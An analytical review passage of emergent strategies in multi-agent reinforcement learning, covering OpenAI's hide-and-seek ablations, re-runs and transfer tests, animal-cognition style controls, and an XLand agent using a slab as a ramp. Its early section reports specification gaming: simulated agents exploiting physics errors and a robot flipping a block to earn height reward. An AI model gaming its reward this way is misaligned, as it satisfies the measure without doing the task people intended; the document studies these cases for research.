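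Lehman and colleagues would probably classify box surfing as what they call unintended debugging, in which evolution exploits a fault unknown to the researchers. When Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures, some twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulator's arithmetic built up and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others, evolved to jump, knocked two of their own corners together and shot into the air. In the video game NERO, players put up walls to teach robots to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls. The NERO case is very similar to hide-and-seek, where agents also benefited from getting over a wall.

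These readings are compatible. The definition of creativity doesn't require correct physics, so Sims's twitching swimmers were creative too. It doesn't require understanding either. Igor Mordatch, who worked on hide-and-seek, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that they might not organise knowledge the way humans do.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argue that whether an unexpected strategy counts as a good solution or a loophole depends partly on what researchers want. Someone testing a learning algorithm can welcome any strategy that earns reward, but someone who wants a particular job done has to care about loopholes. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. Their example at the good end is move 37, an unexpected and pivotal move by the Go program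 AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol. Their example at the bad end is a robot that was supposed to put a red Lego block on a blue one but turned the red block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of that block's underside.

Box surfing falls somewhere between these extremes. A surfing seeker does find the hiders, whereas the Lego robot earned its reward without stacking anything. Surfing violates only an assumption about how agents move. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers are often unaware of making such assumptions, and they expect more of them as tasks become more complex.

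A more practical way to judge each strategy is to ask how much of it would still work if the simulator were fixed. After the developers of NERO closed their loophole, the robots walked around walls. Sims's creatures also evolved other ways of moving after he patched the faults. If agents in hide-and-seek could push themselves only while touching the ground, seekers could still put a box beside a locked ramp and use it as a lookout, but they could not ride it. Fixing the contact error would eliminate the upward launches. The trap in the food-protection game has the best claim to be an invention, because pushing a motionless body into a corner does not depend on an error in the physics and would still work.

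The trap surprised the designers for a different reason than box surfing did. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and designers have expectations both about what a simulator allows and about what agents will do with it. OpenAI admits that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies, so in those cases the simulator allowed something the designers did not expect. Someone who knew that an agent could move the box it was standing on would probably have predicted surfing fairly soon. The trap needed no hidden feature, since the designers had written the rule that kept the seekers still for 100 steps, but Baker and colleagues still call the result "completely surprising".

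The designers could have found the flaw behind box surfing before training by placing an agent on top of a box, making it grab the box and push, and watching whether the box moved. This is easy to say afterwards, and Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it. No similar check of the physics would have revealed the trap, because the designers already knew that every movement in it was possible.

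## Hide-and-seek re-run: when the strategies appear and when they do not

Hide-and-seek agents don't always learn to surf on boxes, or even to use ramps. Baker and colleagues ran ablations, repeating the experiment with one component removed or changed. In some of them, the hiders learned only to run away and use boxes as moving shields.

### Walls and varied starting conditions

One set of ablations narrowed the range of training worlds but kept the amount of experience per update the same.

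| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
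| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Removing the walls had the largest effect. With one agent on each team, it cut the number of stages from six to two, whereas keeping the number and shape of the boxes fixed made no difference as long as the walls stayed.

Baker and colleagues take these results as evidence that random variation helps new strategies emerge. But removing the walls also takes away building material. A hider next to a wall can shut itself in with a couple of boxes, while a hider on an open floor has to fence off every side within 96 steps. In the smaller arena with one corner room, the interior walls are fixed and only the doors change position, yet the agents still went through four stages. Having walls may therefore matter more than varying them. A run in the full arena with fixed walls would help settle this, but the table does not include one.

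Team size mattered only when there were no walls. Three hiders can fence off an open floor more easily than one, and because all the hiders run the same network, a lone hider can benefit from what larger teams have learned. This may be why training with mixed team sizes reached four stages and training with single agents reached only two.

The table gives one result for each setting but not the number of runs or the length of training. Some settings that reached only two stages might have reached more with longer training.

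There is still good reason to expect variety to help. Suppose an untrained seeker has a one in ten chance of getting each step of a ramp attack right: finding the ramp, dragging it to the fort, pointing it at the wall and climbing it. It will succeed in one episode out of 10,000. Suppose also that one episode in 100 begins with the ramp already in place and the seeker beside it, so that only the climb remains. Those episodes alone produce one success per 1,000 episodes overall, ten times the original rate. Once the seeker has learned that a ramp against a wall is valuable, it can learn to drag one there from nearby, and then from further away.

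*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* analyzes an extreme case of the same problem. A player is rewarded only for winning several rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row, and the game ends at the first round it fails to win. With ten rounds, random play earns the reward about once in 59,000 games. If training can restart from any round the player has already reached, the player can learn to win the last round first and then work backwards. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the paper's bounds put it below 700 for ten rounds. Random starting positions help in a similar way, but less, because they only occasionally put an agent near the end of a useful sequence.

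### How much experience the agents need

The default run reached ramp defence after 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames, or time steps of play. Its network had 1.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each update used a batch of 64,000 ten-step chunks of experience, as much as one agent would collect in about 2,700 full episodes.

Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks only slightly increased the number of episodes the agents needed. Runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 chunks never converged. One plausible reason is that small batches contain too few examples of rare successes. If a useful manoeuvre occurs in one episode out of 1,000, a batch of 64,000 chunks contains between two and three examples on average, while a batch of 8,000 has about a 70 per cent chance of containing none. Updates based on the small batches would mostly reflect noise in the agents' ordinary play.

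Larger networks also learned from less experience. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team*, increasing the number of parameters from 0.5 million to 5.8 million made training 2.2 times as sample-efficient. So a re-run with a small network and small batches that produces no ramp use is weak evidence against the original result.

Three other changes slowed learning but did not necessarily stop it. When each agent had its own policy, all six stages still appeared, but they took more episodes. The slowdown makes sense because a separate network learns only from its own agent's experience, while a shared network learns from every agent's. The result shows that the strategies do not depend on teammates sharing a policy.

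The other two changes gave each agent its own lock and altered the minimum number of long boxes. In the main game, any member of a team can unlock what a teammate has locked, and at least three of the boxes are long. Baker and colleagues found that either change could drastically increase the experience required, though they give no figures. Long boxes presumably help because one can close a gap that would otherwise take two boxes. With individual locks, a hider cannot correct a teammate's badly placed box, so early mistakes do the team more harm.

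### Why the value estimate needed to see everything

In the default run, the critic, the network that estimates value during training, receives information about the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues limited the critic to what the agent itself could see and trained with the same amount of compute, the seekers learned to use ramps, but the hiders never learned ramp defence.

The settings of the training algorithm suggest why. It estimates the advantage of an action at step $t$ as

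$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value estimate at step $t$. The term $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at that step: the reward that arrived, plus any change in what the critic expects to follow. The setting $\lambda$ reduces the weight of later errors, because luck and other agents' actions make them a noisy guide to whether the original action was good. Baker and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.998 and $\lambda$ to 0.95, and cut the sum off at the end of a window of at most 160 steps.

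A hider that starts pushing a box at the beginning of the preparation phase waits 96 steps for its first reward. The discount factor alone would leave that reward with 83 per cent of its value. In the advantage estimate, however, its weight is

$$(0.998\times0.95)^{96}\approx0.006.$$

Suppose the push turns all 144 scored steps from seen to hidden. The discounted gain is about 207 points, but the rewards directly add less than a quarter of a point to the estimated advantage of that first push. Nearly all the credit has to come through the value estimate. If the value estimate jumps when the box fills the doorway ten steps after the push, that jump has a weight of 0.59, almost a hundred times the weight of the first reward. Baker and colleagues do not make this calculation, so the value estimate's role here is inferred from their settings.

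It would also explain why training with the restricted critic stopped where it did. A hider inside a closed fort cannot see whether the ramps are locked at the edge of the arena or loose outside the fort. A critic with the same limited view has only the memory of what the hider saw earlier, so it will often give a safe fort and a vulnerable one similar values. Moving a ramp away then seems to bring little benefit. The earlier skills demand less of the critic, because a hider can see the box it has put in a doorway, and a seeker that climbs a ramp into a fort gets its reward almost at once.

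The experiment shows that ramp defence depended on information that no player had. Competition between the teams was not enough on its own, at least with this much computing power. A longer run with a restricted critic might still have produced ramp defence.

Network design mattered less. The default version uses self-attention, which lets the network weigh the objects and agents around it against one another. A simpler version that pooled them needed more episodes to reach ramp defence, but slightly less time, because each update took less computation.

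### Changing the room, the reward and the numbers

The first four stages of the full game also appeared in the smaller arena. Agents there could not lock the ramp, so the hiders took it indoors. This made box surfing nearly impossible, because the seekers had no ramp left for climbing onto a box.

The first four stages also appeared when Baker and colleagues added food to the full game. They put five food pellets close together near the centre, and hiders collected one point per pellet per time step if they were near the food, could see it, and had no teammate in a seeker's view. Hiders could therefore earn up to five points a step from food, compared with one for hiding. They locked the ramps at the boundary and built their fort around the food. Their food consumption fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose with the first forts, levelled off when the seekers started using ramps,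 and rose again with ramp defence. Hiders could thus change where they built forts in response to a new incentive, even though the reward still did not depend directly on boxes.

The game with moving food had no ramps, so it tested only fort-building. The hiders learned to enclose the food region after about 15 billion samples when it was a sixth as wide as the arena, and after about 45 billion when it was a fifth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food. A modest change in how much the agents have to build can therefore decide whether a strategy appears.

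Baker and colleagues also tested trained agents zero-shot with more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had seen in training. The hiders' reward declined gradually with four to six hiders instead of one to three, and with three or four ramps instead of two. Adding boxes made very little difference. Even equally skilled hiders would lose some reward in larger teams, since the whole team loses the point if any hider is visible.

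These results suggest that the hiders had not learned a routine tied to an exact number of objects. The results are weaker evidence of how well the hiders coped, because the seekers had not trained with the extra objects or opponents either. If both teams played worse, the hiders' reward could barely change. Pairing the hiders with seekers trained in the larger games would be a harder test.

### Re-runs by other groups

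Other groups have reproduced the first four stages, but mostly in smaller games and often with extra help. The most complete re-run is in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, which used a corner room with one door, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Episodes lasted only 80 steps, and every agent could see the whole arena. Ordinary self-play produced all four stages under these conditions, so the stages do not depend on OpenAI's training system. The paper's new training method produced them with half as many samples.

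The new method began 70 per cent of episodes from situations the agents had reached before, favouring those where the value estimates were changing quickly or where the two sides' estimates disagreed. While the hiders were learning to build forts, it mostly chose situations with hiders already in the room. It often started the seeker close to a wall while the seeker was learning to use the ramp. Nobody specified that boxes or ramps were important, so the behaviour still counts as emergent. The faster learning supports the idea that lucky starting positions help agents discover tools.

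The researchers timed the stages by turning points in the hiders' reward, which fell to about −20, rose to 30, dipped to 25 and finally reached 40. They also showed example episodes of each strategy. The hiders' reward dipped only slightly during ramp use, and they were still winning on balance, so the seeker's ramp was much less of a threat than the stage labels might suggest.

In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reproduced only ramp use. They trained a single seeker to get into a closed room, while the hider inside followed a fixed policy. Training began with the ramp right next to the wall and the seeker next to the ramp, and moved to harder starting positions as the seeker mastered the easier ones. After 25 million time steps, the seeker succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time. Seekers trained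 on random starting positions averaged 15.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points across three seeds.

Twenty-five million steps is about a thousandth of what OpenAI's agents had played when seekers began using ramps. But this comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, because its seeker faced a ready-made shelter and an opponent that did not learn. The newer result is also weaker evidence of emergence. Although the reward did not include ramp use, the people who chose the easy positions knew how the seeker was supposed to use the ramp.

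Neither study is fully independent of the original. Yi Wu, a researcher on the OpenAI paper, is an author of both, and Chen and colleagues credit early discussions with Bowen Baker and Ingmar Kanitscheider for some of their initial ideas. Kanitscheider was also one of AutoDIME's two researchers. The agents trained by Mei, Fu and colleagues got as far as hiders locking ramps. The AgentGarten agents reached ramp use, but with the help of a pretrained model.

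No outside group appears to have reproduced box surfing. This is only weak evidence against the result, because most of the re-runs could not have produced it. In the arena with one box, the hiders lock that box in the doorway, which leaves the seekers nothing to surf on. Few groups have had the computing power to train agents on the full game for as long as OpenAI did. OpenAI itself saw surfing in more than one setting, since all six stages also appeared with one agent per team and with separate policies.

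The game can now be simulated much faster. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it to run tens of thousands of worlds at once on a single graphics card, at 1.9 million steps a second. They estimate that the 115 billion steps needed for every stage would take about a day and a half, with the first forts and ramp use appearing in under four hours. OpenAI's published simulator would need 40 days to reach those early stages on a fast desktop processor. These projections are based on the simulator's speed and preliminary training tests, and assume that agents in the new version would need the same amount of experience to learn.

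A full run might also turn out differently because the physics has changed. OpenAI used the MuJoCo simulator, while the faster version runs on Madrona, an engine with its own basic physics library. Box surfing could reappear if the new version keeps the same rules of movement. The upward launches from ramps are less likely to reappear, because they probably depended on how MuJoCo handled collisions.

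## Hide-and-seek agents on new tasks: did they learn to use tools?

Playing hide-and-seek gave agents only a small head start on new tasks with the same boxes and ramps, and none on the task most like building a fort. Baker and colleagues tested agents on five such tasks because watching a hider build a fort cannot show whether it could use the same skill for another purpose.

### Five tests with familiar objects

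In the tests, agents received the same kinds of information and had the same actions as in the game. Only the job was new.

| Test | What the agent had to do | What the test was meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, then report how many went each way | Keeping track of objects that are out of sight |
| Lock and return | Find and lock the only box among six rooms, then go back to the starting point | Remembering a place while doing something else |
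| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it was not told, in three rooms that had ramps but no doors | Discovering an order, and remembering which boxes it had visited |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites, with eight cubic boxes to choose from | Moving objects precisely |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with three long boxes and five cubic ones | Moving objects precisely, to build something |

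In sequential lock, boxes can be locked only in a set order, which the agent has to find by trial and error. It also has to climb ramps to get from room to room. The other four tests don't require ramps.

For every test except object counting, Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the agents, meaning they continued training the hide-and-seek networks on the new task. They first randomized each network's final layer, which turns its internal representation of the situation into a choice of action. They did the same for the value estimate. A hider therefore started each of these tests acting more or less at random, however well it had built forts. It could still learn faster than a new agent if the rest of its network represented the situation usefully.

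In the object counting task, the agent could not move. The researchers left its network unchanged and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory. If the classifier does well, the agent's memory contains information about where the boxes went, but the agent may never have used that information to decide what to do.

The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from random networks and agents that had first trained with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. The second comparison matters because a long time spent moving around the simulator might give an agent an advantage over a new one, even if it has never played hide-and-seek.

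### Small gains, and none on shelters

Across three seeds, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on lock and return, sequential lock and construction from blueprint than both the agents trained from scratch and those trained with count-based exploration. On object counting, they did slightly worse than the count-based agents. On shelter construction, they reached the same reward as the agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer.

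With only three seeds, chance could have decided the order of the groups on any one test. The lack of a large gap between the groups is a more reliable result. Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes dragging boxes into place and locking them. If they had learned a general way of doing this, they should have had a big advantage over agents that had never moved a box. OpenAI acknowledges that hide-and-seek did not greatly improve the agents' final performance or how fast they learned.

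Baker and colleagues also tested checkpoints (saved copies of the agents) from each stage of the game. Later checkpoints did better on the memory and navigation tasks. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had learned only to run and chase, did about as well as agents that could build forts and defend them against ramps.

This result, probably the most informative of the five tests, suggests that the small gain on construction from blueprint did not come from tool use, because agents had it before they used any tools. They may have learned something simpler during the chasing stage, such as how to steer or judge where things are.

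### Entangled skills or routines for one game

OpenAI argues that the agents had a "latent skill" for moving objects precisely, but could not apply it to other tasks after only a little further training. In this view, the skill is entangled with everything else the network learned. Whenever a hider moved a box, it was also working against a time limit, keeping track of teammates and preparing to shut itself in. Nothing in training pushed the network to represent moving a box separately from hiding from the seekers. Fine-tuning on a task without hiding may therefore also damage the ability to move boxes.

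Baker and colleagues add that the three tests that showed gains probably required only the network's way of representing a scene. The agents would have needed to reuse a skill to do better on the other two, which is harder.

A simpler explanation is that the hiders had no general skill to reuse. They may have learned routines that depended on the game, such as pushing the nearest box towards a doorway while the seekers are frozen. These routines must have been fairly flexible, since layouts changed every episode and the hiders coped with extra boxes they had not trained with, but routines that work for many doorways could still be useless for enclosing a cylinder.

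The long training could also have made the networks slow to learn anything new. This explanation is less convincing, because the late checkpoints would then have done worse on the building tasks than the early ones.

Poor results on shelter construction are expected whether the agents learned entangled skills or only routines, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could instead try a better way of reusing the network. They could keep the whole trained network, including its final layer, and train only a small add-on that changes its input, for example by making the cylinder appear to be a teammate. If fort-builders then enclose the cylinder quickly and first-stage agents do not, the fort-builders had a reusable skill that ordinary fine-tuning failed to reach. If fort-builders have no advantage with any method of this kind, they probably had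 only routines.

An easier experiment would need no further training. Researchers could fix one hider in the middle of a room and leave its teammates free to move. The whole team still loses points if a seeker sees the fixed hider, so the others have a reason to bring boxes to it. If they build around it, they can apply what they know about building to a new target. If they shut themselves in a corner as usual and leave it exposed, the case that the hiders learned routines becomes much stronger. Removing the seekers would be a poor test, because the hiders would have no reason to build anything.

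In the version of the game with food, hiders learned to build forts around the food, but only by training in that version, so this result leaves open whether the agents can use tools on new tasks.

OpenAI expects agents trained in more varied environments to learn skills that generalise better. Even if they do, that would not show which explanation is right for hide-and-seek, because varied training could either separate an existing skill from the rest of the network or create a new skill.

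### Competition compared with curiosity

Baker and colleagues also included the agents trained with count-based exploration in a broader comparison, to find out whether agents need an opponent to start using objects in interesting ways or whether rewarding them for exploring is enough. Rewards for exploring are called intrinsic motivation because they depend on what is new to the agent rather than on winning or completing a task.

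In count-based exploration, the reward for reaching a state $s$ falls as the number of earlier visits rises. A common formula is

$$r(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits so far, including the current one. The first visit is worth 1 and the hundredth is worth 0.1. The researchers have to decide what counts as a different state, and this turned out to matter a great deal.

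In the first version, the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, so a single agent could reach a new state only by moving a box, and it moved boxes a lot. A second version added the boxes' rotation and velocity. A third had one to three agents and included everything that hide-and-seek agents observe. Box movement fell substantially as the state included more information.

Suppose, for example, that the floor has 900 squares and holds one box. If only the box's position counts, there are 900 possible states, and an agent that never touches the box stays in one of them. If the agent's own position counts too, there are 810,000 states, and the agent can visit 900 of them and collect a lot of reward by walking around without touching the box.

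The researchers also tried random network distillation, a method designed for large observations that do not repeat exactly. One network, with fixed random values, converts each observation into a set of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers, and the agent's reward is the prediction error, which is larger for unfamiliar observations. When agents received the full observations, this method did slightly better than count-based exploration.

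Baker and colleagues conclude that count-based exploration works in a complex world only if someone picks out the interesting features by hand, and that competition works without this step. The claim about count-based exploration is well supported. Counting only box positions comes close to rewarding box movement directly, so the agents that moved boxes most are also the poorest examples of emergence. However, the third version changed both the number of agents and the description of the state, so the new description may not explain all of the last drop.

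The second half needs more qualification, since lockable boxes and a preparation phase also helped the hide-and-seek agents. According to OpenAI, agents trained by competition behave in ways people can more easily interpret, such as building shelters, while agents trained to explore move objects around without any obvious purpose. But an exploring agent has no one to hide from, so it has no use for a shelter. Hide-and-seek is also a children's game, so it is not surprising that people recognise what agents do when they play it.

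Box movement is also a weak measure of meaningful interaction. An agent that drags a box twenty metres across an empty floor scores higher than a hider that moves a box one metre into a doorway and locks it, although the hider has achieved more. Locking every box early, the hiders' final defence in the full game, prevents the later movement that would raise the score.

The transfer tests are a fairer comparison because they measure results. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the exploring agents on some tests but worse on object counting. This may be because the exploring agents earn reward for new arrangements of boxes, so they have more reason to remember where each box went than hiders, who mainly need to know where the seekers are.

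### Altered tools and useless look-alikes

Researchers who study animals have long had to separate understanding from habit. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes how people have both overestimated and underestimated animals' abilities. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the 1900s for doing arithmetic, was responding to cues that his owner gave unknowingly. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward until later research showed that the container used to move it had distracted them. They did much better on other tests of the same ability.

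Someone who watches a film of hiders building a fort could overestimate the agents' skill, while someone who looks only at the shelter test could underestimate it. In that test, the agents had to protect a cylinder, which they had never had to do before, and the researchers had just reset their final layer. A poor result might be due to these changes rather than to a lack of skill.

A common way to avoid both mistakes is to offer two similar tools, only one of which works. In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) mention an experiment in which children had to get an object out of a narrow tube with a pipe cleaner. By age four, children could choose a hooked pipe cleaner over a straight one. A child who had learned only that pipe cleaners are useful would have no reason to prefer the hooked one.

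Researchers could run a test like this in hide-and-seek by putting two boxes near a doorway, one just long enough to close it and one slightly too short, and counting how often a hider takes the right one. The lengths would have to be new to the agents, because they had millions of episodes to learn which of the usual boxes fit. The agents would also have to be able to detect the difference. They receive a description of each object instead of a camera image, so repainting a ramp would not change what they observe. If a ramp were unusually slippery, a seeker might not find out until it tried to climb it. None of the five transfer tests included a useless look-alike.

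### Applying these controls to artificial agents

Allen and colleagues built a similar control into a puzzle game called Virtual Tools. The player chooses one of three unfamiliar objects and places it somewhere in a two-dimensional scene, and then the objects fall and collide. The aim is to get a red object into a green area. Twelve of the first 20 levels form six matched pairs. The two levels in a pair look almost the same but differ slightly in their objects or goal. A player who responds to the general look of a scene will make the same move in both.

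The 94 people who took part did not do this. They solved 81 per cent of the levels on average, usually within a few attempts. In every pair, they needed different numbers of attempts for the two levels, and in four of the six pairs their first moves also differed. First moves are better evidence of understanding than later ones, because the players had not yet seen what any move would do.

A deep reinforcement learning agent did far worse, solving levels at a rate barely above chance, even though Allen and colleagues had trained it on 4,500 randomly generated levels and let it keep learning during the test. Practice on many similar puzzles had not given it a general method for solving them.

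Another model averaged 4.24 attempts per level, close to the human average of 4.48. It started with moves that would affect at least one object, tested them in an imperfect internal simulation of the physics, and used the results to choose better ones. Its performance on the first 20 levels dropped when the researchers removed any of these three parts. However, the researchers had given this model its knowledge of physics, so its success does not show that an agent could learn the same things by playing a game.

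Allen and colleagues point out that the hide-and-seek agents learned from thousands of years of simulated experience, far more than people need. Their result with deep reinforcement learning is only indirect evidence about those agents, because they used a different training algorithm and a game without opponents.

The Animal-AI Environment is closer to hide-and-seek. It is a three-dimensional simulated laboratory in which an agent pushes blocks, climbs ramps and collects balls that stand for food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes puzzles modelled on two well-known animal experiments. In the puzzle based on the trap-tube task, only one of two blocks can be pushed without knocking the food into a danger zone. In the one based on the string-pulling task, only a U-shaped block can pull the food out. An agent that has only learned to push blocks will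 often fail both.

The software can also generate copies of a puzzle that differ only in details that should not matter, such as the colour of a wall. If an agent's score drops when the colour changes, the agent was relying on the colour.

Voudouris and colleagues trained two learning systems on these puzzles for 25 million steps each. One used PPO, the algorithm also used to train the hide-and-seek agents, and the other was Dreamer-v3, which learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings. Both were trained on one version of each of the 300 puzzles, then tested on all three versions. PPO stayed at or near chance on most of the ten levels. Dreamer-v3 beat chance on four levels, but not on causal reasoning, where the agent has to use movable objects to reach the food.

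Children aged six to ten did better overall than the best entries in an earlier competition, but they also found causal reasoning difficult, so failing that level doesn't prove that an agent lacks an ability every child has. The training was also short. The standard hide-and-seek run had used more than a thousand times as many steps by the time ramp defence appeared, so PPO's failure here is weak evidence about what a fort-building agent would do.

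*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) suggests that abilities that go together in animals may not go together in AI. The hide-and-seek agents seem to be an example. The hiders had no head start on walling in a cylinder, although they could already wall themselves in and people would expect that skill to help.

Researchers have since given similar problems to language models. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control the Animal-AI agent on 40 puzzles that 59 children had also attempted. The models solved some of the easiest puzzles but scored close to zero on the later levels, which include tool use. Their controls were much coarser than the children's. A model wrote a short script of movements, saw one image after it ran, and could write at most 30 scripts per puzzle. The models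 often narrowly missed the food, so some failures probably reflect poor steering rather than poor reasoning.

The following year, *DeepPHY* (2025) tested models that process images and text on interactive physics games, including Angry Birds and Cut the Rope. Most could not beat a simple baseline. The leading commercial models of the time, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally could, but remained far behind people. Newer models may well do better on both sets of tests.

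Work from 2026 has focused on what happens when the usual tool is missing. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a small grid world, in which an agent normally pushes a brown box onto a lava tile to free a ball. Without a box, it has to find another object to do the same job. Trying every object could take a very long time and might be dangerous. In a simulation, researchers can instead change one property of an object at a time, such as whether it moves, to learn which ones matter. The same technique would work on the boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek.

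In *ToolDex*, Elmoghany, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,853 trials of people using everyday objects as tools, often as substitutes for the usual ones. Four or five other tools lay on the table as distractions. The researchers say models trained on images and text have shown promise in choosing tools but are still limited in turning those choices into physical actions.

Robots trained on these recordings would be copying people, so their tool use would not be emergent, but the way ToolDex divides its data is still useful for testing emergent tool use. Some of its tests hold back a tool, an action or a target altogether. Others hold back only a combination of familiar parts. For example, a robot might have seen people use a spoon, cut things and handle a cake, but never cut a cake with a spoon. The hiders faced a similar problem in the shelter test, since they knew how to move boxes and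 close gaps but had never had to build around a cylinder.

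## XLand: a ramp made from a slab

An XLand agent used a slab as a ramp to reach a raised floor, even though it had never trained in a world where its target started out of reach. This is potentially much better evidence than the hiders' forts that an agent can use objects in a new situation, although the agent's success was partly luck.

### Worlds, goals and gadgets

An XLand world is a three-dimensional landscape of tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between some of them. A program fills in the tiles according to rules about which tiles can be next to each other, then takes the largest connected stretch of floor as the playable area. It also scatters movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a world nine tiles square can have more than $10^{16}$ layouts.

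Each player sees a small colour image from its own position and receives a description of its goal. The goal can combine several relations with "and", "or" and "not". Players are 1.65 metres tall, and two things count as "near" each other if they are within a metre. An object or player counts as "on" a floor if it touches the floor's upper surface. Players hold objects with a beam.

Episodes last 900 steps, and an agent earns a point for each step in which its goal holds, so one that takes 300 steps to reach its target can score at most 600. Each player also carries a gadget. A tagging gadget sends another player back to its starting point, and a freezing gadget fixes an object in place.

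No XLand goal refers to a slab. The 212 basic relations that make up the goals cover the two players, five floor colours, and the cubes, spheres and pyramids, so an agent could never earn reward directly for what it did with a slab. If agents learned anything about using slabs, it was because slabs helped them reach another goal or because they treated slabs like the objects that the goals did include.

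### Training in worlds with a way up

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous generation. According to DeepMind, each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, spread over about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. That averages about 65 full episodes per task, whereas the hide-and-seek agents played hundreds of millions of episodes of one game.

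In all of those tasks, the agent could walk to everything its goal mentioned. The world-building program put every player, object and floor named in the goal inside the playable area, where ramps connected the levels. To make it still less likely that agents would practise on hopeless tasks, the task generator sampled ten episodes of each task before accepting it and checked that the agent was likely enough to beat a player that acted at random. It would have rejected a world with a target the agent couldn't walk to, unless the agent could already reach that target some of the time by other means.

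But this guarantee applied only to the start of an episode. A player could throw the target onto a raised tile outside the playable area, and the agent would then have to find another way up. Agents could also have learned to climb on objects as a shortcut. If placing a slab against a ledge saves an agent 50 steps compared with walking to the ramp, the agent can earn up to 50 extra points. The agent may therefore have already learned to use a slab as a ramp before it did so in a world where nothing else would work. Counting how often agents climbed on objects during training would show how new the behaviour was.

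The 42 probe tasks include versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, tests of whether an agent remembers an object it can no longer see, and three tasks named for tool use. The final agent averaged 585 points across the set, 65 per cent of the maximum.

### The episode

The agent's goal was to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but no ramp led there. The agent first moved around a red block, apparently looking for a ramp, which had been sensible in every world it had trained in.

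Then the agent began throwing objects around. About five seconds into the episode, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab with its gadget, which kept it from slipping. A moment later, it saw the pyramid with the frozen slab leading up to it, and the agent's value estimate rose rapidly. It walked up the slab and reached the pyramid.

Training used a discount factor of 0.99, which helps explain the jump. If an agent reaches its target after $k$ steps and then scores on every step for a long time, the discounted reward is

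$$\sum_{j\ge k}0.99^{\,j}=100\times0.99^{k}.$$

An agent 300 steps from its target should therefore predict a value of about 5, and an agent 50 steps away should predict about 61. The value estimate mostly measures how soon the agent will reach the target. When the estimate rises sharply in front of the slab, the network is predicting that the agent is now close to reaching the pyramid.

Stooke and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent understands it has found a solution. That is reasonable if "understands" means only that it recognises a way up. The network had learned from thousands of training worlds that a slope up to the target leads to reward. It would probably have made the same prediction if the researchers had put a ramp there themselves.

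### Why the agent threw things

Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have a general habit of moving things around when stuck, and that it may also have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects.

If the agent was searching, it should have looked at the spot where each object had been before moving on. It should also have ignored objects too small to hide a ramp, and stopped once it had checked the rest. Two other probe tasks put the target in plain view but block the direct route, which should suit an agent that searches well. The agent scored on the task where it had to reach a floor, but never on the one where it had to reach a cube. So it did not search reliably, at least when it could already see the target.

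The agents' habit of moving objects around is easier to explain by how they were trained. Many XLand goals depend on where objects are, so an agent that keeps moving them will sometimes satisfy a goal by accident. The first two generations were also rewarded for repeatedly switching the goal on and off, which encouraged them to interfere with the world. Later generations began by imitating them.

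A habit like this could produce ramps without any plan. Suppose that each throw has a 5 per cent chance of leaving an object in a usable position against the ledge. Over 20 throws, the chance that at least one of them works is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64.$$

The agent then only has to notice when something useful has happened.

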